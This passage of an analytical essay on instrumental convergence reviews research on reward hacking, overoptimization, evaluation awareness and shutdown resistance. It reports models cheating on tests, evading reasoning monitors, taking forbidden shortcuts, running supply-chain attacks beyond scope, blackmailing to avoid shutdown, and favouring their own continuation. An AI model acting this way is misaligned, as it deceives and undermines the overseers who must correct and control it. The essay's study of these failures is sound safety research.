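Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step, and the test takes one step in which it earns nothing. If the card works, the agent earns 1 in every later step. With 10,000 steps left, including the test, the test is worthwhile if the card has more than about a 1 in 6,700 chance of working. With three steps left, the chance must exceed 75%.

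In an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions that the paper needs:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical mechanism that delivers it.
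4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

Cohen names designs that would break some of these assumptions. A program that has only seen chessboards would probably favour the simple explanation that reward comes from winning, so assumption 3 fails. Assumption 4 becomes doubtful for an agent that cares only about the near future and fails for one that has stopped learning. Physically sealing the agent and its operator in a room might rule out interference, which would break assumption 5. But he thinks developers will seldom adopt such limits by accident. He gave a 10% chance that all dangerously advanced agents built by people who ignore the problem would break at least one assumption,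 and he called his estimates deliberately optimistic.

The limits Cohen lists exclude from his argument much of how companies use language models today, because developers often deploy a model with fixed parameters that no longer learns from reward. But he expects continual learning to be too useful to give up. If he is right, the argument will apply to more systems than it does now.

The agent in this argument needs a model of where its reward comes from, but not of its own code or processor. An AIXI-like agent might therefore defend the camera and neglect the computer that chooses its actions. Cohen accepts that an agent won't tamper with something it doesn't model as changeable. Engineers could also build an agent that assumes in all its predictions that nobody presses the off switch, and it would not try to protect the switch.

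He doubts that this would help. The agent might start a second program to secure its reward, because a plan that relies on constant instructions from one machine is fragile. Pressing the switch would then stop the original agent but leave the second program running. So a gap in a system's self-model protects people only if the system's plans depend on what the self-model leaves out.

### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

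In 2019, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed deliberately building an AI without a self-model. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, which he labelled preliminary brainstorming, describes a system that learns to predict missing pieces of data from the internet. Its model of the world gives the system no special place. The system might learn from the news that an AI project is using a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it would have no way to conclude that it is that project.

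To get a cure for cancer, the operators would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody finds one in the next ten years, and then carry out the research it describes. The search covers possible histories of the world and does not take into account what people will do with the answer. Byrnes argued that this would rule out manipulation, self-preservation and the rest of Omohundro's drives.

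The wording of the query also matters. Asking for a likely scenario keeps selection weak, as in the outcome pump when firefighters were already on their way. Byrnes admitted that the description might still leave out a side effect, such as a plague that kills everyone, and he relied on follow-up questions to reveal it. He also noticed that the oracle, having read about its own success, might predict that the next cure will come from an oracle in Mexico, and would then have to predict its own answers. He suggested asking only about scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to AI.

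One critic agreed that an optimizer without a self-model would probably be safe but said nobody knew how to build one. A system that models its own effects on the world can predict the world better, so training might produce a self-model even if nobody wanted one.

Another critic argued that strong search could accidentally find ways to affect the world. He recalled a program that beat its competitors by taking up so much memory that they couldn't run, though it had no information about them. In reply, Byrnes distinguished two levels of optimization. At level 1, a system stumbles on an action with good consequences and then repeats it, as a population of bacteria does. At level 2, it takes the action from the start because it foresees the consequences. He accepted that any program can optimize its physical surroundings at level 1, but he thought level 2 was far more dangerous and required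 a system that models the world and knows its own place in it. He asked for an example of a catastrophe that didn't involve foresight.

The critic answered with a story about a program that fills memory with zeros. By chance, the program finds a security flaw that gives it access to more memory, then finds network requests that return more zeros. Eventually it floods every communication channel with signals, and the radiation kills all life on Earth.

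Such an accident is more plausible if each step towards it raises the score. Suppose the route to disaster has ten steps, and a random try finds each one with a probability of one in a thousand. If only the complete route raises the score, a random attempt succeeds once in 10³⁰ tries. If every step raises the score and the system keeps what works, it needs about 10,000 tries. The evolved circuits that picked up radio signals from nearby computers took a short route with rewards along the way. Building a weapon in secret offers few such rewards, so Byrnes's reply is more convincing for the worst scenarios than for smaller accidents. The zeros story assumes that every stage is rewarded and that nobody intervenes while the network fails.

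### Self-preservation through selection

Bacteria resist antibiotics without representing antibiotics or themselves. The susceptible ones die, and the survivors' descendants inherit the resistance. Another commenter on Byrnes's post applied this reasoning to AI projects, arguing that if some prediction systems happen to have biases that make people less likely to shut them down, those biases will become more common among the systems that remain.

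For example, suppose a thousand forecasting services start up, and a hundred of them happen to flatter their customers. Each year customers keep 90% of the flattering services and 80% of the honest ones, and nobody starts a new one. The flattering share grows from 10% to 27% after ten years and 54% after twenty, without any service having to predict its own cancellation.

Byrnes answered that engineers also copy features they like from one camera to the next, and that nobody finds this alarming. The comparison is reassuring as long as people choose the features for good reasons and can see what they are choosing, but flattery spreads because it influences the people who choose.

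Selection protects a system much less well than foresight does, because it works only against threats that have already removed some of the competitors. It couldn't prepare a system for the first serious attempt to shut it down, but a system with a self-model could plan for one. Self-preserving behaviour in general therefore doesn't require Premise 7, though the sudden and well-planned resistance in Omohundro's argument does seem to.

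### What language models represent about themselves

Byrnes gave a future descendant of the language model GPT-2 as an example of a self-unaware system. Language models have since become the main test of whether training on text produces a system without a model of itself.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions. The examples never described the behaviour, yet the models afterwards described themselves as inclined to take risks, so they had some information about their own dispositions.

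In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of tests and ordinary use from 61 datasets to see whether models could tell the two apart. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both the model and the humans did better on transcripts of an AI agent at work than on transcripts of conversations.

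A model could do this by noticing artificial wording, without connecting the test to itself. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, is more informative. It describes training OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test of their alignment. The paper also reports evidence that the models' picture of their situation affected what they did, since they acted covertly less often when they were aware of the test and more often when they were not.

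The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has since become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported that the model recognized tests so often in Apollo's early testing that Apollo gave no formal assessment of its alignment.

These results don't cleanly refute Byrnes, because developers train current models well beyond predicting text and usually tell them that they are AI systems. But the results do show that companies have not built the self-unaware oracle. Premise 7 now holds for leading language-model agents in the modest form that the argument needs, because they can represent themselves as systems that people test, retrain and replace, and they can act on that information. Their self-models are probably patchy, and a model may not know which computers it runs on, but an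 agent that can run commands on those computers can often find out.

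## Experiments that vary the strength of optimization

The theorems on imperfect objectives imply that the same objective can do good under weak optimization and harm under strong optimization. Researchers can test this by keeping an objective the same, optimizing it harder and checking whether people get what they wanted. Checking is the expensive part because it usually takes a great many human judgements.

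### A model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train much smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

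They applied optimization pressure in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both methods, they measured the distance d from the starting model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence in natural-logarithm units. The gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

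reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting model's average score is set to zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast answers improve at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors lower their scores later.

Both curves rise to a peak and then decline. Under the best-of-n formula, the peak comes at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than the starting model's. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gains disappear at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

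| Answers sampled | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, nobody would sample enough answers to lose all the gains. Reinforcement learning can reach a larger d, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

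Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They could also use the proxy's size to predict how high the gold score would peak, since it peaked higher with larger proxies. This partly answers Maier and colleagues, who argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. But finding these patterns required a gold model that could score any number of answers, which a developer who wants to please actual people doesn't have.

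The decline means the proxy's errors cannot have been both normally distributed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues think optimization pushed the answers outside the range the proxy had learned to score. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true of every answer in its training data but false of very long ones.

Fresh judgements should therefore help. Developers could divide the training into k rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a peak k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. It resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about people who revise a proxy before it does too much harm.

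The same curve has since appeared in training methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fit results from these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold model in these experiments.

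These experiments support the claim that more optimization of a flawed but useful objective eventually makes results worse. However, the decline they measured was in the quality of answers to ordinary requests. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

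Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the agent more capable instead of only selecting more strongly among its outputs. They built nine flawed objectives in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed objective and scored them on the true one.

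True reward fell in five of the nine cases as the agents grew. In four of these it fell suddenly, when agents above a certain size adopted a different strategy. In one case, agents controlled cars joining a highway and were rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Small agents merged their cars and slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and left the highway clear.

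Stopping the merging car can raise the average speed. If nine highway cars and one merging car all travel at 24 metres per second, the average is 24. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 30, the average rises to 27, but the merging car never finishes its journey. The designers wanted short journeys, and average speed had been a reasonable substitute until an agent found this strategy. Someone who had watched only the smaller agents would have had little warning of it.

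Pan and colleagues also increased the agents' ability in other ways. When they let traffic agents control acceleration more finely, the proxy score hardly changed but the true reward fell. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both the proxy score and the true reward, then lowered the true reward.

The type of flaw seems to matter. True reward fell in only one of the four cases where the objective measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and in four of the five where the objective measured something different or covered too small an area. Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the earlier example in which even a small weight on homes preserved some of them.

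Whether a result counts as harm also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward included the political cost of restricting people before many were visibly ill. Many public health officials would have preferred the larger agent's policy.

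### Later work on language models

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside a model when it starts to exploit its reward. They tracked the main directions in which training altered the network's parameters and found that these directions changed much more in runs that ended in reward hacking than in clean runs. Confining the updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed hacking on mathematical problems but did not prevent it, and performance held up better. So the direction of training matters as well as its amount.

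Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to exploit, but this has not held consistently across models from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test in which eight open reward models had to choose between a good answer and one written to exploit them. The models' average accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several much smaller models on most types of exploit. Gao and colleagues held the training data fixed while they varied model size, but the comparison of these eight models did not.

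### Reward hacking in Anthropic's production training

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks becomes worse in other ways. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, mostly by training it on documents that described them. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen so that those tricks would earn a reward.

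The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had not rewarded any of these other behaviours. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

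Several remedies worked. In one, the researchers changed only the wording of the training prompt, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

The comparison is valuable because the two versions differed in little except whether cheating was permitted. Both trained on the same tasks for the same rewards, and both ended up exploiting them almost completely, so the optimization pressure on the objective was about equal. The researchers' explanation is that a model which cheats against its instructions comes to act like the sort of character who would do that, and the text it learned from links that character with other kinds of bad behaviour. Cheating with permission does not imply that sort of character.

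A defender of the thesis can point out that the new prompt didn't stop the cheating, and that the wider misbehaviour appeared only once training had gone far enough for the model to learn that cheating was rewarded. Strong optimization was therefore still necessary, but it wasn't sufficient for most of the harm outside the task, since a sentence or two of framing removed most of that harm at the same strength. The experiment is also better evidence that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour than of how often it does, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating was possible.

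### Cheating by stronger and weaker models

Another approach is to give finished models of different strengths the same tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this in July 2026 with tests in which models try to break into simulated computer systems. All five models sometimes took shortcuts or prohibited actions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, its successor GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and its more powerful Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

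These rates don't rise with strength. The differences between the OpenAI models could be due to chance, since the figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The gap between the two companies' models looks larger than any effect of strength within either company.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had previously tested with the same software. It counted a model as cheating when it exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. METR published no percentage, but its estimates of Sol's ability show how much the cheating mattered. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time:

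| Treatment of cheating | Estimate for Sol |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Under its usual rule (the first row), Sol scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. By that measure, the model that cheated most was not the strongest. But the rule lowers a model's ability score when it cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, so strength and cheating are hard to separate. METR also believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, much as the wording of instructions did in *ImpossibleBench*.

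### Attacks in simulation by Astra and Sol

AISI compared GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, with other OpenAI models. It gave the models a security task inside a simulation and watched for supply chain attacks on targets outside the scope of the test. These attacks slip harmful code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

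Here the rate does rise with strength, but the three models would fall in the same order if they were equally willing to attack and differed only in skill. If Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% and 16% would produce the published figures. A skill gap that large is believable, since in a later AISI test against a well-defended simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

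Skill is probably only part of the explanation, because AISI also found that Astra took various unsanctioned actions more often than the older models, including deceiving developers under false identities. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack.

Astra was more careful in one respect, because it often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a person. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have lowered the rate considerably.

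These rates are a limited guide to real use because AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and nothing real was at stake. According to Help Net Security, AISI's main worry was that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. That could have raised the rate if Astra acted as though nobody would get hurt, or lowered it if Astra acted as though it was being observed.

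### Abler models that misbehave less

In OpenAI's alignment tests of the same two models, however, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Socket, a security company, reports some of the numbers in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra was flagged more often than Sol, though, for searching for passwords and other credentials. These figures come from OpenAI, which sells both models. They need not conflict with AISI's, because a model that breaks rules less often in ordinary work can still break them more often in a situation that invites a particular kind of attack.

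Some experiments with better control over strength also had encouraging results. In Pan and colleagues' Atari game, one flawed objective rewarded survival and penalized shooting. Larger agents flew more skilfully, lived longer and scored more points, so the true reward rose along with the proxy. Some agents, however, found a bug that let them survive by not moving. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. They tested only two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

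The more recent *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a wider range of model sizes, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, in models that handle images as well as text. Larger models hacked less often, and a better reward design reduced hacking further, but the rate was still 11.9% with the best combination of size and reward. Larger models may hack less because they can do the task properly. If so, their advantage should disappear on tasks that are impossible or too hard for them.

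METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since testers who catch overt cheating would probably also catch something worse. It said that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. OpenAI reports that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

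Harm can also rise while the rate of cheating falls. CyberScoop points out that cheating could become a worse problem even at a constant rate, as models learn more effective ways to do it. A model that cheats half as often as its predecessor but does three times the damage each time causes 50% more harm. None of these studies measured damage in a way that allows this comparison.

### Strength, training history and the objective learned

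Sol and Astra differ in more than strength. OpenAI may have changed the training data, the tasks it rewarded, the safety training and how it responded to earlier misbehaviour. Any of these changes could raise or lower the rate of attacks. If Sol had been trained on tasks where cheating was easy and Astra had not, a comparison of the two would partly measure the effect of that difference in tasks.

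Newer models may already have learned to exploit rewards, or learned not to, before an experiment begins. Some researchers avoid this problem by using older models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports experiments on two small models from before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a standard part of training. Using older models makes the results easier to interpret but less informative about current systems.

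A model's learned objective is even harder to isolate. A model that cheats on a programming test might be trying to get the highest score, but it might also have misread what the user wanted or be repeating a habit that training rewarded. Only the first explanation clearly involves strong optimization of a fixed target. The Anthropic experiment shows that two models can earn the same reward in the same way yet behave very differently elsewhere, so a high score is not enough to identify a model's objective.

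Pan and colleagues could isolate the effect of strength because they trained each agent from scratch on the same objective and changed one thing at a time. But their agents could do very little. The one on the highway ramp controlled only the acceleration of a few simulated cars, so however large it became, about the worst it could do was leave a passenger stuck. Astra and Sol can attempt far more harmful things, but outsiders cannot retrain them at ten strengths with everything else held constant.

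## Experiments that test for the drives in language-model agents

Researchers can test Omohundro's argument on today's systems. If agents protect themselves and gather resources because this helps with almost any goal, then agents with quite different tasks should do it, and they should stop when it no longer helps. Which company trained the agent should also matter little. In language models, this behavior depends on its usefulness largely as predicted, but it varies between developers far more than the argument suggests.

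### Seven office tasks, each with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do. The agents worked at a command line on an isolated system, where they could explore policy documents, logs and tools. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the instructions didn't mention.

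| Task | Shortcut that counted as instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| Validate an audit of a token ledger | Moving tokens into a restricted reserve so that the audit passes |
| Keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall | Taking another team's credits without the finance department's approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Using a more privileged account that belongs to someone else |
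| Continue a software release during maintenance | Overriding the maintenance controls |
| Save an AI training run before a cost limit ends it | Disabling the cost or shutdown controls |
| Finish an analysis before the agent's virtual machine closes | Tampering with the machine's shutdown |
| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Hiding notes for its own future sessions |

A program checked the state of the system afterwards to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent reported. The researchers call all seven shortcuts instrumental behaviour "for brevity", though they say some are only closely related to the classic drives. They ran each model three times on every task under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

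Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and these two models produced two thirds of the cases. No other model exceeded 6.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Lack of skill probably does not explain the low rates, because agents completed 98.9% of tasks when the official procedure worked.

The conditions made a large difference:

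| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Baseline plus monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with the task described as critical | 4 |
| Critical task, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

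(The paper gives most of these results as differences between conditions, and the figure for monitoring is what remains of the total.)

In the two conditions that gave agents the same permission to take the shortcut, they took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is the clearest sign of means-end reasoning. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, but even then agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs and usually left the task unfinished. Telling them that the task was critical had no effect, so the available options mattered more than the prompt's emphasis on success.

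Few of the 86 cases look like misunderstandings. Other AI models reviewed the logs and confirmed that in 83 cases the agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before acting. In one blocked run, for example, the approved steps still left a team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and stopped.

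Three tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases: the budget shortfall, the software release and the closing virtual machine. They involve taking resources, removing an obstacle and avoiding shutdown, so several of the drives did appear in different kinds of work. But each task came with its own shortcut. Agents that needed credits took credits, and agents whose machine was about to close interfered with the closure. Target-independence makes the stronger prediction that agents would gather credits or guard their machine whatever their task was. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that their results don't establish this. Agents also took almost no useless shortcuts, so there is no sign that they were collecting resources for later, although their tasks were so short that they had little to prepare for.

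### A model that judges its own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for self-preservation by looking for inconsistent decisions. Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because training may have taught it to say no. They used a program to generate 1,000 cases in which a company could replace one AI system with another whose average test scores were up to five percentage points higher. Each model judged every case twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The scores stayed the same between the two judgements, so a model that judged by the scores alone would give the same answer both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model favoured whichever system it was playing.

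A model that tossed a coin each time would have a rate of 25%, so the lower rates are hard to interpret by themselves. But that model would also vote against its own role 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues say such votes were extremely rare.

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose from 20.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 61.3% for its successor, GPT-5.2. When models played the system in use, they often invented switching costs that they dismissed when they played the replacement. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better. It persisted in a version of the test where the system in use was a known security risk, with rates between 31% and 78% in the six models tested.

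The paper presents this as a test of instrumental convergence, but the results only weakly support Omohundro's argument. His chess robot resists being switched off because nobody else will play its games. An agent that wants the company to be well served, however, should welcome a better system, so it works against its own goal when it resists being replaced.

More reasoning also lowered the rate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b went from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B went from 85.6% without reasoning to 41.6% with it. If models were working out that survival serves their goals, more reasoning should have raised the rate. A simpler explanation is that they argue for the side the prompt assigns them, and that reasoning helps them notice the actual question. Reasoning may also help them recognize that they are being tested. Telling one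 reasoning model that it was in an evaluation cut its rate from 33% to 20%, but didn't lower the rate for the version without reasoning.

A low rate does not guarantee good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with lower scores, in 51% to 100% of trials. They suspect that its training made it too deferential.

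### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested sixteen models from several companies as agents with access to a fictional company's emails, as Chin (2026) recounts in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and they had seen nothing similar in real use. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made the behaviour rarer but didn't end it.

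Blackmail can serve an agent's assigned goal when the company's plans conflict with that goal. An agent that only faces replacement has much less to gain from blackmail, because its successor can carry on the work, but Anthropic found that some models resorted to it even in runs without a goal conflict. This fits Omohundro's argument less well than the cases with a conflict do, and it suggests that the models either learned an attachment to staying in operation or imitated characters who have one.

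Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Chin, however, reports that Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied in Palisade's first trials.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the causes of shutdown resistance in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except going straight to shutdown as a failure. When the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, the model allowed the shutdown in 84% of runs. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs, though that result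 is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. It also complied every time when they added that a newer model would replace it. The same wording ended resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied fully when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive. This is convincing as an argument against a drive to survive for its own sake. But Omohundro's argument also predicts the last result, since an agent that has finished its work loses nothing by shutting down. The models seem to have resisted because shutdown would interrupt a task, and they stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that the task mattered less.

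### Whether the experiments support fears of catastrophe

Thorstad reconstructs how people use such results to argue for existential risk. They reason that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, so some future systems probably will too, and so some will resist even when their actions would cause a catastrophe. He thinks sceptics can accept all but the last step. Palisade studied a single task in which nobody could be harmed. Once the instructions were explicit, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4, and Thorstad suggests that results from the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also points out that clearer wording eliminated the behaviour in Google DeepMind's tests.

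In the best reply to this, a commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that an agent does not need a lasting wish to survive, because it can work out afresh in each task that staying on would help. The same reasoning will favor many other unwanted actions, and although developers can forbid any one of them, they cannot list them all in advance. A defender of the post answered that a single general rule might be enough, such as never doing anything that the model's creators would object to if they fully understood it. If models reliably obey rules like that, the worst dangers become much easier to manage.

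A follow-up to *Instrumental Choices* offers some evidence on this disagreement. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, again blocking the official procedure. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, a specific prohibition in the prompt, and an approved way to record that the task was blocked. The general reminder reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortcuts from seven runs in nine to none, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from six to four. The samples are too small to conclude more than that general rules help a lot with one model and less with another.

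*Instrumental Choices* also answers part of Thorstad's criticism, because it covers seven tasks and ten models and finds some rule-breaking even where the rules were clear. It doesn't answer his point about stakes. An agent's moving 500 credits between two teams is little evidence of what it would do if its actions would cause a catastrophe, and no ethical experiment could test that directly.

### Imitation or means-end reasoning

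Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people pleading for their lives and machines resisting shutdown. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in ten of twelve models, and suggests that the models were recombining what humans have written about survival. This explanation is plausible for self-preservation language, but a working plan is harder to copy.

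Anthropic's researchers came to favour a similar explanation for the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any examples of agents using tools. They think the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and blackmail remained just as effective a way to avoid shutdown, so means-end reasoning alone can't easily explain the drop.

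Developers can also teach self-preserving behaviour directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on answers that gave reasons for its continued operation, such as unfinished work. The trained model then argued against being shut down in conversations with another AI.

If agents are imitating stories, their behavior should depend on how closely a situation resembles a familiar one, whereas if they are using means-end reasoning, it should depend on whether the action would work. The dull office tasks in *Instrumental Choices* fit means-end reasoning, because agents almost never took a useless shortcut. The blackmail scenario fits imitation better, because names and stories changed the result. Both could operate in the same model, and the harm to the person being blackmailed would be the same either way. The difference matters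 for the thesis because means-end reasoning should carry over to any agent that plans well, while imitation gives no reason to expect the same conduct from a strong optimizer trained on something else.

### What training leaves of target-independence

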